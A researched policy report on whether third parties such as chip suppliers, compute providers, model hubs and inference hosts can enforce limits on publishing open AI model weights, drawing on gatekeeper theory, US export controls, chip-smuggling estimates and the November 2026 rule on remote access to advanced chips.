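# Enforcing limits on the release of AI model weights through chip suppliers, compute providers, model hubs and hosts

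## What must a release limit control, and when can third parties enforce it?

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that hold what the model learned in training. Anyone who has the file can run and alter the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models on servers they control and sell access to the models. Other developers publish their weights for anyone to download, which is called an open-weight release. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, drew wide attention to the practice in January 2025 with its reasoning model R1. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, counts DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot among the firms whose cheaper, customisable open models now compete with the closed American ones.

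In practice nobody can undo the release of a model's weights. Buytaert (2026) argues for openness by default in *Responsibility follows control*, but grants that a developer who has published weights cannot withdraw every copy, monitor how people use the model or keep its safeguards in place. The safeguards are easy to get around. In *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of an April 2024 workshop with GitHub, Partnership on AI warned that outsiders can do so by fine-tuning, which is further training that changes a finished model's weights and behaviour.

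A release limit bars anyone from publishing model weights above a set threshold of capability or training compute. The case for one is that a developer can no longer interrupt misuse of a model once its weights are public. In autumn 2026, the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). It is less clear whether open models add much to the worst harms. Buytaert wrote in July 2026 that he had seen no public evidence of an open-weight model making mass-casualty or comparably systemic harm much easier, though he thought it was a matter of time.

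### Why one publisher is enough

Suppose ten developers can each build a dangerous model, and each independently has a one-in-ten chance of publishing the weights. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent, so at least one publishes roughly two times in three. These numbers are invented, but each additional capable developer increases the risk in general, because the public gets the weights if any one developer publishes.

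Real developers also watch each other, which can make things worse. TechNode, in *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), reported in December that DeepSeek had adopted a framework with conditions for future releases, including restrictions on opening weights. The business outlet Inc. Russia describes its three tiers. DeepSeek will assess each model separately for cyberattack, chemical and biological weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control:

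- L1: the model is weaker than the strongest open models in the area concerned. DeepSeek can publish it after the prescribed checks.
- L2: the model matches or beats the open leaders but trails the best closed systems. Publication needs a further risk assessment and the approval of an internal ethics committee, and may come in stages.
- L3: the model equals or exceeds the leading closed systems in at least one dangerous area. DeepSeek must show a sufficient safety margin before it publishes, and can otherwise delay the release, substitute another version or restrict some capabilities.

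Every tier is defined relative to competitors' models. If Z.ai publishes a model that is very good at breaking into networks, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model drops from L2 to L1 even though it hasn't changed. Likewise, an L3 model becomes an L2 model when the closed laboratories move ahead. This is reasonable to the extent that publishing a model weaker than those people can already download adds little danger. But if several laboratories reason this way, the least cautious one sets the standard for all of them.

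Restraint was uneven by late 2026. Alibaba released the newest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights, Ding and Anderson report, and Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their latest models. But Z.ai had already released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, after security reviews, and Alibaba's decision did not affect the copies people had already downloaded.

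Partial restraint can still be useful. Before it published GLM-5.3, Z.ai warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems, and a delay helps if defenders use it to make repairs. But a limit that only most developers respect mainly delays access. Buytaert would let a government block a release only if it is clear that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would do more than shift access to another country or distribution channel. The second condition concerns enforcement, which could come from the companies that a publisher cannot easily do without.

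### Four stages, and the firms behind them

A chokepoint is a stage of making, publishing or using a model that depends on a few firms, which can refuse to take part. The path from training to use has four stages.

| Stage | What happens | Firms it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Production | A developer trains the model | Chip suppliers; compute providers, which rent out chips |
| Publication | Someone posts the finished weights for the first time | Model hubs, such as Hugging Face, which store and distribute other people's weights; ordinary file hosts |
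| Circulation | Others copy, modify and repost the file | Model hubs and file hosts; no firm in particular when users pass the file among themselves |
| Use | People run the model, or products built on it | Compute providers; inference hosts, which run the model on their own servers for paying users; payment processors; app stores; none of these when users run the model privately on chips they own |

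Developers depend on others much more at some stages than at others. Training a frontier model requires large numbers of chips from a concentrated industry, while posting a file requires only an internet connection. Circulation may not require any company at all. Copyright enforcement went through the same change a generation ago. Zittrain (2006) observes in *A History of Online Gatekeeping* that before computer networks, mass infringement typically required a business to pay for the copying and distribution. Afterwards, the same volume could come from "the sum of minor favors among friends and strangers".

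Someone who has downloaded a model still faces practical obstacles to using it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, which makes weights available, from access, which is the ability to do something with them. Its worked example is Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta with 405 billion weights. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, the model takes up 810 gigabytes of memory. An Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so loading the model takes 11 chips, and working with the longest inputs takes 12. Quantisation, which stores each weight at lower precision, halves the memory at 8 bits and lowers the minimum to 8 chips. The paper estimates that the chips cost at least $300,000 at 16 bits and $200,000 at 8 bits, excluding servers.

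Most individuals will not spend that much, so they rent chips or pay an inference host, and either way they depend on a company to run the model. A criminal group with money can buy the hardware outright. Anyone can avoid the expense by using a smaller model. Solaiman and colleagues note that an 8-billion-weight version of DeepSeek's R1 runs on a personal computer. DeepSeek made it by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

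Stopping a model's production, stopping its publication and reducing its use have different results. If a gatekeeper stops production, the file never exists, so nobody can leak or steal it. If it stops publication, the file still exists and stays unreleased only as long as everyone who holds a copy keeps it private. Once both have failed and copies are circulating, the remaining firms can still affect how many people run the model, at what price and under how much monitoring. An inference host that drops a dangerous model at that stage may do real good, but it has not enforced a release limit.

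Much of the disagreement about policy comes from people wanting it to achieve different things. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for abandoning export controls that miss their aims and contends that firms providing access to models are often in the best position to act. That is plausible for misuse through hosted services, but it offers little help against someone who has the weights and the chips to run them. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) starts from the premise that control is lost once weights are published, and concludes that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

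### Kraakman's conditions

Legal scholars who study third-party enforcement use "gatekeeper" to mean a third party that can prevent a wrong by withholding its cooperation, as an accountant can by refusing to sign a fraudulent company's books. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should impose liability on people who might be able to prevent misconduct but are not its main perpetrators or beneficiaries. He set four conditions, which Zittrain later applied to the internet.

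Third-party enforcement is justified only if penalties on the wrongdoer are insufficient. Whether they are depends on who releases the weights. A company with offices and bank accounts in the enforcing state has plenty to lose, while an anonymous leaker or a foreign laboratory may have nothing within the state's reach. A fine also cannot undo the publication of weights, which strengthens the case for preventing it.

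Gatekeepers must also lack adequate private reasons to act. Most lack them, since the harm from a released model falls largely on strangers while the firm keeps the revenue from hosting and chip sales. They are an imperfect fit for Kraakman's typical gatekeeper, who gains little from the misconduct, because chip suppliers and cloud companies profit from open models in the ordinary course of business. According to a 2026 article in Lawfare, when Washington began to discuss liability for hosting Chinese models and the Treasury Secretary called sanctions a possibility, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations responded with a letter against broad restrictions. The letter suggests that such firms will not volunteer for broad enforcement, though it does not prove bad faith and its signatories may well be right about the costs.

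Reliability is the hardest condition to meet. Gatekeepers must be able and willing to prevent the wrong "regardless of the preferences and market alternatives of wrongdoers", in Kraakman's words. Chip suppliers may come close to meeting this condition for the largest training runs, but a model hub does not if the releaser can post the same file elsewhere within the hour. Zittrain gives the example of Grokster, a file-sharing company that lost in the US Supreme Court in 2005. The defeat had no practical effect on the distribution and use of that kind of software, because newer networks had no central service for a court to shut down.

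Finally, the law must be able to induce gatekeepers to detect violations at reasonable cost. A hub can cheaply compare an upload with a list of forbidden files, but a fine-tuned or quantised copy no longer matches the listed file exactly, and finding out whether an unfamiliar model exceeds a capability threshold requires testing it. Kraakman distinguishes bouncers, who turn people away on simple criteria, from chaperones, who monitor a client through a long relationship. Blocking a listed file is a bouncer's task, while judging what a customer is training over several months is closer to a chaperone's and costs more.

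Liability can also discourage detection. Zittrain recounts two American defamation cases from the 1990s. The online service CompuServe escaped liability because the court believed it could not screen what users posted, while its rival Prodigy faced the stricter liability of a publisher because it did screen posts. The Prodigy court acknowledged that the company might now prefer to become more passive. Congress soon overrode the decision, but any rule that treats a hub that inspects uploads more harshly than one that does not would bring back the incentive to avoid screening.

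### Four kinds of releaser

Kraakman's conditions give different answers for different people, so it helps to fix who is trying to publish.

A careless uploader posts weights without knowing or checking whether the limit covers them. The usual case is a hobbyist who fine-tunes somebody else's model and shares the result. Partnership on AI similarly distinguishes reckless use, which stems from misguided or uninformed action, from intentional misuse. A warning or a refused upload will normally be enough to stop a careless uploader.

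A firm is within a state's reach if it has staff, assets or customers there, and the state can then give it orders directly. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, inside or outside the country. Khawam writes that Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time and disabled both models for all customers worldwide. This is strong evidence that a state can make such a firm act quickly without a gatekeeper's help, but weaker evidence about open weights, because Anthropic still controlled all access to the models. If it had already published the weights, the directive would not have stopped anyone from running a copy.

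A well-funded laboratory protected by another state can train its own models and ignore foreign orders. Chinese developers are the obvious example, although their own government may still restrict what they release. Webster points out that Xi Jinping's speech in July 2026, which many took as an endorsement of open releases, also called for security and controllability, and he thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance these with openness. In the autumn the Chinese commerce ministry proposed to ban exports of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure or government networks, and its draft could also limit the overseas deployment of "world-leading" language models. A foreign government can try to deny such a laboratory chips or make its models harder to use abroad, but only the laboratory's own government can readily forbid it to publish.

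A thief or insider already has finished weights, so controls on production come too late, and there is no training run for a compute provider to notice. The weights can also be carried on a portable drive, since Llama 3.1 405B takes up only about 405 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight. The thief or insider may have no business to protect, and needs to publish the weights successfully only once.

The protected laboratory and the thief are the clearest cases of a determined releaser, someone who will spend money and time and take legal risks to publish despite a limit. A firm within reach of enforcement can become a determined releaser by moving abroad. The careless uploader is probably the easiest to stop, so a high count of blocked uploads may be very weak evidence that a limit stops the others.

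### Five tests for a gatekeeper

Kraakman's first condition concerns the releaser. His other three conditions and his concern for innocent third parties yield five tests for any company a government might enlist.

- Coverage: how much of the relevant activity passes through firms that the rule binds?
- Ability to detect: can the firm tell, from what it sees or could reasonably check, that a customer or a file falls under the limit?
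- Willingness to act: will it refuse when refusal costs it revenue, and does the law give it a reason to?
- Available substitutes: where does the releaser go after a refusal, and how much money or delay does the move cost?
- Cost to lawful users: what do people who have done nothing wrong lose in privacy, money or access?

The share of activity a third party handles today is easy to confuse with how hard that party would be to replace. A hub might carry nearly every open model in circulation and still be a poor barrier, because releasers use it for convenience and a determined one could do without it. A chip supplier's high share is better evidence of a strong barrier if no other supplier can make comparable chips, because buyers who were refused would have few alternatives.

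The burden on lawful users deserves more attention than the older theory gave it. Kraakman counted the friction that gatekeeping creates for innocent parties, but Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, objects that traditional accounts still treat the people subject to gatekeeping mainly as sources of misconduct and pay little attention to their rights to expression, privacy and association. She also notes that private gatekeepers take on public functions without the duties that bind officials. Van Loo, in *The New Gatekeepers*, sees promise in making firms police others, especially when regulators are short of resources, but warns that bad design creates broad, unaccountable authority. For example, a model hub that is penalized for missing a forbidden model but not for removing a harmless one has a strong incentive to remove both. The researcher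 who uploaded the harmless model may then have nobody to appeal to.

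## Can control of chip supply decide who is able to train frontier models?

Stopping a model's production would do more than stopping it at any later stage, and chips are the part of production that governments have tried hardest to control. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explain why by comparing the inputs to AI. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share, whereas a chip is a physical object, and if one buyer has it another does not. They argue that four properties make computing power, or "compute", a good place to intervene:

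- Detectability: training a large model often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power.
- Excludability: a seller or a government can physically keep chips from a buyer.
- Quantifiability: computing power is easy to measure, report and verify.
- Concentration: a few firms dominate chip design, fabrication and lithography, the step that prints circuits onto silicon.

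All four still hold to some degree in late 2026. But they are properties of chips, and a release limit concerns files.

### How well the four properties hold

How concentrated chip supply is depends on the step of the supply chain. Nvidia designs the most widely used AI chips, but Google develops its own line, the TPU, with Broadcom. According to *AI chips*, a collection from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. Together, these chips had the computing power of 2 million Nvidia H100s, twice the previous quarter's total. Nvidia alone therefore could not reliably shut a buyer out, but a government with authority over both American companies, Nvidia and Google, might be able to.

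Fewer companies make AI chips than sell them. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of Nvidia's chips and also makes Google's. It prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML produces. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* explains that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has no access to EUV and has to make fine circuits through repeated exposures on older equipment. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours strict controls, attributes China's inability to make AI chips at scale to American and allied restrictions on manufacturing equipment. If that is right, the strongest point of control is the chip manufacturer or its equipment supplier, rather than the company that sells the chip.

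Control of chip supply has affected where chips end up. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself.

Large sites are also fairly easy to detect. Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But a data centre's size does not reveal which model its owner is training, let alone whether the owner will publish the weights.

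The number of operations in a training run can be calculated by multiplying the number of chips, the speed of each, the share of that speed the run achieves, and the run's duration. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at 16 bits, so 10,000 of them running at 40 per cent of that speed for 90 days perform about 3 × 10^25. A chip seller knows only the number of chips and their speed, and cannot tell from the sale how the buyer will divide the chips between training and other work.

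A rule that counts only a chip's arithmetic speed will underrate chips like Nvidia's H20. The H20 has about 15 per cent of the H200's arithmetic speed, but its memory bandwidth is so high that ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes it as arguably better than an H100 for running finished models.

### American controls since 2022

The ability to exclude others from the chip supply has had one long test, in US export controls on China. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales of advanced chips to China on 7 October 2022, and BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised those rules a year later. The controls were meant to protect national security and America's lead in AI, not to stop the publication of weights, so they are evidence about whether a state can deny chips to a rival and only indirectly about release limits.

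Nvidia responded with slower chips that stayed under the thresholds. Most of the roughly one million Nvidia chips that went to China legally in 2024 were of this kind, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. BIS then closed some of the gaps by controlling high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, in December 2024 and requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025. By then Chinese buyers had probably bought about 1.5 million H20s, ChinaTalk estimates, and legal purchases from foreign suppliers came to more than 460,000 H100-equivalents (the amount of any chip that matches one H100 in computing speed). Later rules do not remove those chips from Chinese data centres.

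In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips. It covers chips below set limits on memory bandwidth and total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800, below the limit of 21,000.

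An exporter must certify, among other things, that American customers will not face delays, that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to American users, and that the buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory must also test samples to confirm that the chips perform as the exporter claims. These conditions protect American supply and keep chips from prohibited users, but they do not address what a permitted buyer does with a finished model.

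Chinese policy also affected the result. Customs officials initially blocked H200 imports, according to reports cited by TIME. Beijing later made exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

The next rule tightened controls again, this time outside China. From 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the US government sees an elevated risk of diversion. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the parties file monthly reports, according to the National Law Review (2026). A separate part of the rule covers foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation told Hindustan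 Times that the four Asian countries had become hubs both for chips on their way to China and for chips that stay in those countries and are rented by Chinese laboratories.

US officials had drafted AI chip restrictions on Malaysia and Thailand by July 2025, according to Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns*, so buyers had well over a year's notice before the rule arrived.

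Once the rule was in force, Nvidia seems to have gone further than it required. CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, a Financial Times story from late November, cites three people who said that Nvidia had told manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping servers to the four Asian countries. They did not know whether the halt was temporary, and Nvidia declined to comment. Nvidia had booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, though some of it was for sales elsewhere. The halt therefore suggests that a chip supplier will give up revenue when the legal risk is high enough. Halting shipments to whole countries also blocks orders from buyers with no connection to China, whom the licence system would judge individually.

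### How many chips got through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed public estimate of chip smuggling. It estimates that a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's compute and 3 per cent of the world's.

Epoch AI's figure blends two estimates. The first is based on court documents and press investigations, which describe chips equivalent to about 282,000 H100s that were diverted from legitimate supply chains or went missing. Epoch AI lowered this number to account for false allegations and shipments that may never have arrived, then scaled it up on the assumption that authorities and journalists detect about a quarter of all diversion. This produced a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second estimate, 700,000, is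 based on the Chinese resale market. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of vendors by the likely volume each sells, then added an allowance for buyers who bypass vendors.

The estimate depends heavily on a few uncertain inputs. Two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for nearly nine-tenths of the documented total, and neither set of allegations had gone to trial. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say that an intermediary bought about $2.5 billion of servers, but specifically trace only about $510 million worth to China. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* warns against confusing the two figures. The detection rate is based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

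Other estimates share a source, so their similarity is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. ChinaTalk's earlier figure of 452,000 H100-equivalents extended a 2024 estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), and Epoch AI's resale model also draws on it. In its account of that work, CNAS (2025) reports finding 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, and calls the data patchy and probably unreliable.

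Trade records provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to another Epoch AI analysis. At the high end, the research firm SemiAnalysis claimed in November 2026 that restricted Nvidia hardware drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this to 1.5 to 2.1 million chips, depending on the chip model. SemiAnalysis did not publish its method, so its claim is much weaker evidence than the gap in the trade records.

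Individual cases show why chips still reach buyers who are supposed to be excluded. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have* reports that Taiwanese authorities charged several people over 74 servers that were allegedly moved to China using forklifts and shipping containers, although Nvidia's chief executive had said such machines were too big to smuggle. In the Supermicro case, the accused allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers and removed labels with a hairdryer. Nvidia requires buyers of high-end servers to accept inspections, but it and Supermicro often leave these to local salespeople, who have an incentive to complete the sale. Chinese law does not forbid resale, so vendors there can advertise openly.

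How well a release limit works depends on whether any one laboratory can assemble enough chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* similarly argues that AI strength in the race between the two countries depends on the compute concentrated in a single project. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips is about as large as the entire fleet of xAI, a leading American laboratory, at the end of 2025. Many small buyers probably hold part of that stock, but even a fraction of it in one place could train a strong model.

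### Huawei as the alternative supplier

A developer that the US government cuts off can also buy from Huawei, though so far its chips are a poor substitute. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that Huawei would produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia that year. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, delivers roughly half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, and without foreign supplies of it, Huawei's share could drop to around 1 per cent by 2028.

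Estimates from people who argue for tight controls are close to this. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed, very generously, that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027, and still put Huawei's total computing power at only 5, 4 and 2 per cent of Nvidia's. Futurum is more optimistic about China and expects it to stop depending on foreign AI processors in 2027 or 2028. It cites Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI processors, which rose from $340 million in late 2023 to $4.73 billion at the end of 2025. But revenue in a protected market is weak evidence of how the chips compare with foreign ones.

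Even a small share of Nvidia's output is a large number of chips, however. Nvidia's sales are growing quickly, so Huawei's output can fall as a percentage of Nvidia's while the computing power available to Chinese laboratories rises. Because of the gap, those laboratories will probably struggle to match the largest American training runs, but they may still be able to train a model that crosses a fixed danger threshold, especially as better algorithms reduce the compute that a given capability requires.

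Chinese laboratories still prefer American chips for training. Fedasiuk cites research by a former OpenAI employee which found that nearly every leading Chinese model had been trained on frontier hardware. This supports both sides of the argument, because chips matter enough that developers go to great trouble to get them, but four years of controls did not stop them from doing so.

### Checking where a chip is

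Location verification is a proposal to check where a chip is by timing its replies, instead of relying on labels and site visits. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of *t* milliseconds means the chip is at most 100*t* kilometres away. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres, a range that includes Kuala Lumpur but not mainland China.

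A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, since congestion also causes delay. The scheme needs trusted servers near where the chips should be, and a key that the owner cannot extract and put in another machine. With both in place, a dummy server with a real server's label would fail the test.

In December 2025 Nvidia described an optional service that customers could install to monitor their chips, but a smuggler would presumably not install it. Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, a bill from May 2025, proposed compulsory location verification for export-controlled chips. The 2026 export rules use other methods. January's rule uses laboratory tests to establish how fast a chip is before it leaves the United States, and November's makes suppliers collect records of how foreign data centres screen their customers.

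Failing verification must also have a consequence. A chip that stops responding may be in Shenzhen or in a warehouse with no network connection. A supplier could refuse further sales to its owner, which would deter cloud companies that need new chips every year but not a shell company that plans to vanish after one order. Or the chip could stop working unless it regularly received a fresh authorisation. This would be far more effective, but it would also give whoever issues the authorisations the power to switch off other people's computers.

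Sastry and colleagues discuss several mechanisms that go further:

- An international registry would record who owns each AI chip.
- Limits on chip-to-chip networking would leave chips useful for small jobs but make it hard to combine thousands of them in one training run.
- Remote enforcement would let an authority restrict a chip after its sale.
- Multiparty control would require several parties to approve a risky training run before it could start.

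The 2024 paper found that ideas for governing compute varied widely in readiness. Some were being piloted, while others needed fundamental research. The paper's authors disagreed about which of these mechanisms, if any, were desirable. A more direct idea, a chip that runs only approved weights, depends on being able to identify those weights.

New hardware would spread quickly. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that continued, then one year after a mandate took effect, chips sold since then would make up 60 per cent of all the compute ever sold (1 − 1/2.5), and after two years, 84 per cent. The older chips would be a small share of a much larger total, but they could still train any model that people can train with them now.

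Location checks also miss some of the most important cases. Fedasiuk says, citing the White House, that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia servers in Thailand. A location check would not have flagged this training, because the servers were where they were supposed to be.

### Selecting by owner instead of intent

The American rules sort buyers by where they are and who owns them. An American company that wants chips in Malaysia to train a model whose weights it intends to publish needs no licence under the November rule, as long as the parties file monthly reports. A Chinese company that plans to keep its weights private may not get the chips at all. The rule may still reduce open releases, because several of the leading Chinese laboratories publish their models, but this side effect would end if those laboratories stopped publishing or American ones published more often.

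A government could try to restrict the publication of weights through the conditions of sale for chips. The November rule offers a precedent. If a foreign data centre starts using its chips to provide restricted access to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs authorisation, even if the chips have not moved. A rule could similarly treat publishing weights above a threshold as a change of use, though neither 2026 rule does this. However, a supplier would usually not learn of the breach until the weights appeared online, and taking away the chips then would not undo the release.

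The condition would therefore work mainly as a threat to cut off future supply, which could be serious for a laboratory that needs more and better chips for each new model. But if Washington denies chips to a Chinese laboratory whatever it does with its weights, the laboratory gains nothing by keeping them private. Case-by-case licences like those of January 2026 would provide more leverage over publication than a ban, but they would also supply the computing power to train a stronger model. People who want chip controls to slow China down and people who want them to prevent open releases may disagree about whether that trade-off is worthwhile.

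Controlling chip supply cannot stop some people from releasing model weights. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing from any controls, partly to protect privacy, though they acknowledge that narrow models can be dangerous even if they use little compute. Controls designed this way would not cover a hobbyist who fine-tunes an existing open model on a few chips, and a thief or insider who has finished weights needs no training chips.

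## Can companies that rent out computing power stop a training run?

A compute provider keeps its chips in its own buildings, bills for them by the hour and can cut a customer off halfway through a training run, whereas a chip supplier usually doesn't know what happens to its chips after selling them. The company that operated Moonshot's servers in Thailand, for example, could have known who was using them.

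*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require compute providers to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks, as banks do. Providers would verify customers' identities, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. The duty would apply only above a threshold of compute, which the government would adjust over time so that it covered only frontier developers. Egan and Heim thought the scheme would also need officials able to design and enforce it with industry, and similar rules in other countries. They considered it more precise than existing proposals, and a provider can indeed refuse one customer without refusing a whole country.

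In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024) proposed four roles for compute providers: securing models and infrastructure, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules against customers who break them. American policy started with record-keeping when President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to require cloud companies to report certain large training runs by foreign customers. It also set 10^26 operations as the level above which developers had to report their own runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

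### What a provider can tell about a workload

Heim and colleagues argue that a provider can learn how much compute customers have used, and whether they were training a model or running a finished one, without reading their data.

The amount of computation is the easier of the two to estimate. A provider knows how many chips a customer had, how fast they are and, unlike a chip seller, how long the customer had them. It lacks only the share of peak speed that the customer achieved. That share is typically 40 per cent, so the provider can estimate the amount from the bill alone, probably to within a factor of three.

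A provider can look at power draw and network traffic to tell training from other work. In a conventional training run, thousands of chips work at a nearly constant rate for weeks, exchange data after every step and pause at intervals to save a copy of the model. When a company serves a finished model to users, the load rises and falls with the time of day, and small groups of chips work independently of one another.

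Training can be harder to distinguish from ordinary use now that developers put more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Much of that work is simply running the model. A customer who wants to hide a training run can also generate dummy traffic or split the work among several accounts. These methods make training somewhat less efficient, but someone determined to release a model may accept that.

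To enforce a release limit, a compute provider most needs to know whether a model will be good at breaking into networks and what the customer will do with the weights. It could not learn the first from power use and traffic, even if it could use them to identify the workload perfectly. It could not learn the second either, since training a model for publication involves the same computation as training one to keep private.

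Checks by compute providers cover only rented compute. Google and Meta train on chips in their own data centres, so no separate company can verify them or turn them away. A government can require such firms to report their training runs, but it is then regulating the developer directly rather than through a compute provider.

### Section 744.24, step by step

The American rule of November 2026 is the most ambitious attempt to use compute providers for enforcement. Since 2023, Chinese companies had been unable to buy the most advanced American chips legally, but they could apparently rent them in other countries. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations. Business Standard (2026) cites an Institute for Progress estimate that such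 remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. Its stated aim is to undermine the ability of companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips. Section 744.24 addresses rented compute by restricting the supply of hardware. A company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, too much computing power to the wrong customers.

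Suppose a server maker has an order from a Norwegian data centre that rents capacity to a Chinese laboratory. Norway is not one of the five countries to which chip shipments in general now need a licence, but section 744.24 applies worldwide.

The server maker must first establish whether the data centre has restricted customers. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A Chinese laboratory's subsidiary in Singapore is therefore still restricted. But according to *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm AnJie Broad, a company is not restricted merely because it has a Chinese founder, Chinese employees or a minority shareholder from China.

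It then has to find out how much computing power those customers get. The limit is 12 million "aggregate TPP", the sum of the TPP ratings of the chips involved. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), 758 H100s, 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s or five racks of its GB200 systems exceed it. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 and rescinded before BIS enforced it, would have let a customer receive more than twice as much each year without a licence.

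AnJie Broad considers it unsettled whether the limit applies to each restricted customer or to all of them together. If ten Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s in the Norwegian data centre, the operator is far below the limit when customers are counted separately but well over it when they are counted together.

An operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing the chips among connected buildings, because BIS counts capacity across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital link is enough for facilities to be counted together, though AnJie Broad reads the rule as excluding those that share only an owner.

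The server maker may need a licence even when access to the chips is indirect, such as when a Norwegian company rents them to train a model for a Chinese one. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that this requires sellers to know more about their customers' business. Checking who owns a customer is not enough, because a company register will not show whom the customer is training a model for.

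Under the rule, the server maker must obtain information about the data centre's own KYC checks, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls the data centre's customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the server maker knows of a prohibited use unless the server maker resolves the doubt before shipping. Both companies therefore have a strong reason to make sure the information is handed over. As a result, the data centre may give the server maker ownership details of customers with no connection to China, and the server maker may pass them to BIS.

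If a licence is necessary, BIS decides case by case, and none of its usual licence exceptions apply. Even a data centre that had no part in importing the chips needs authorisation if their use changes after delivery. WilmerHale points out that data centres run by American companies abroad are not exempt.

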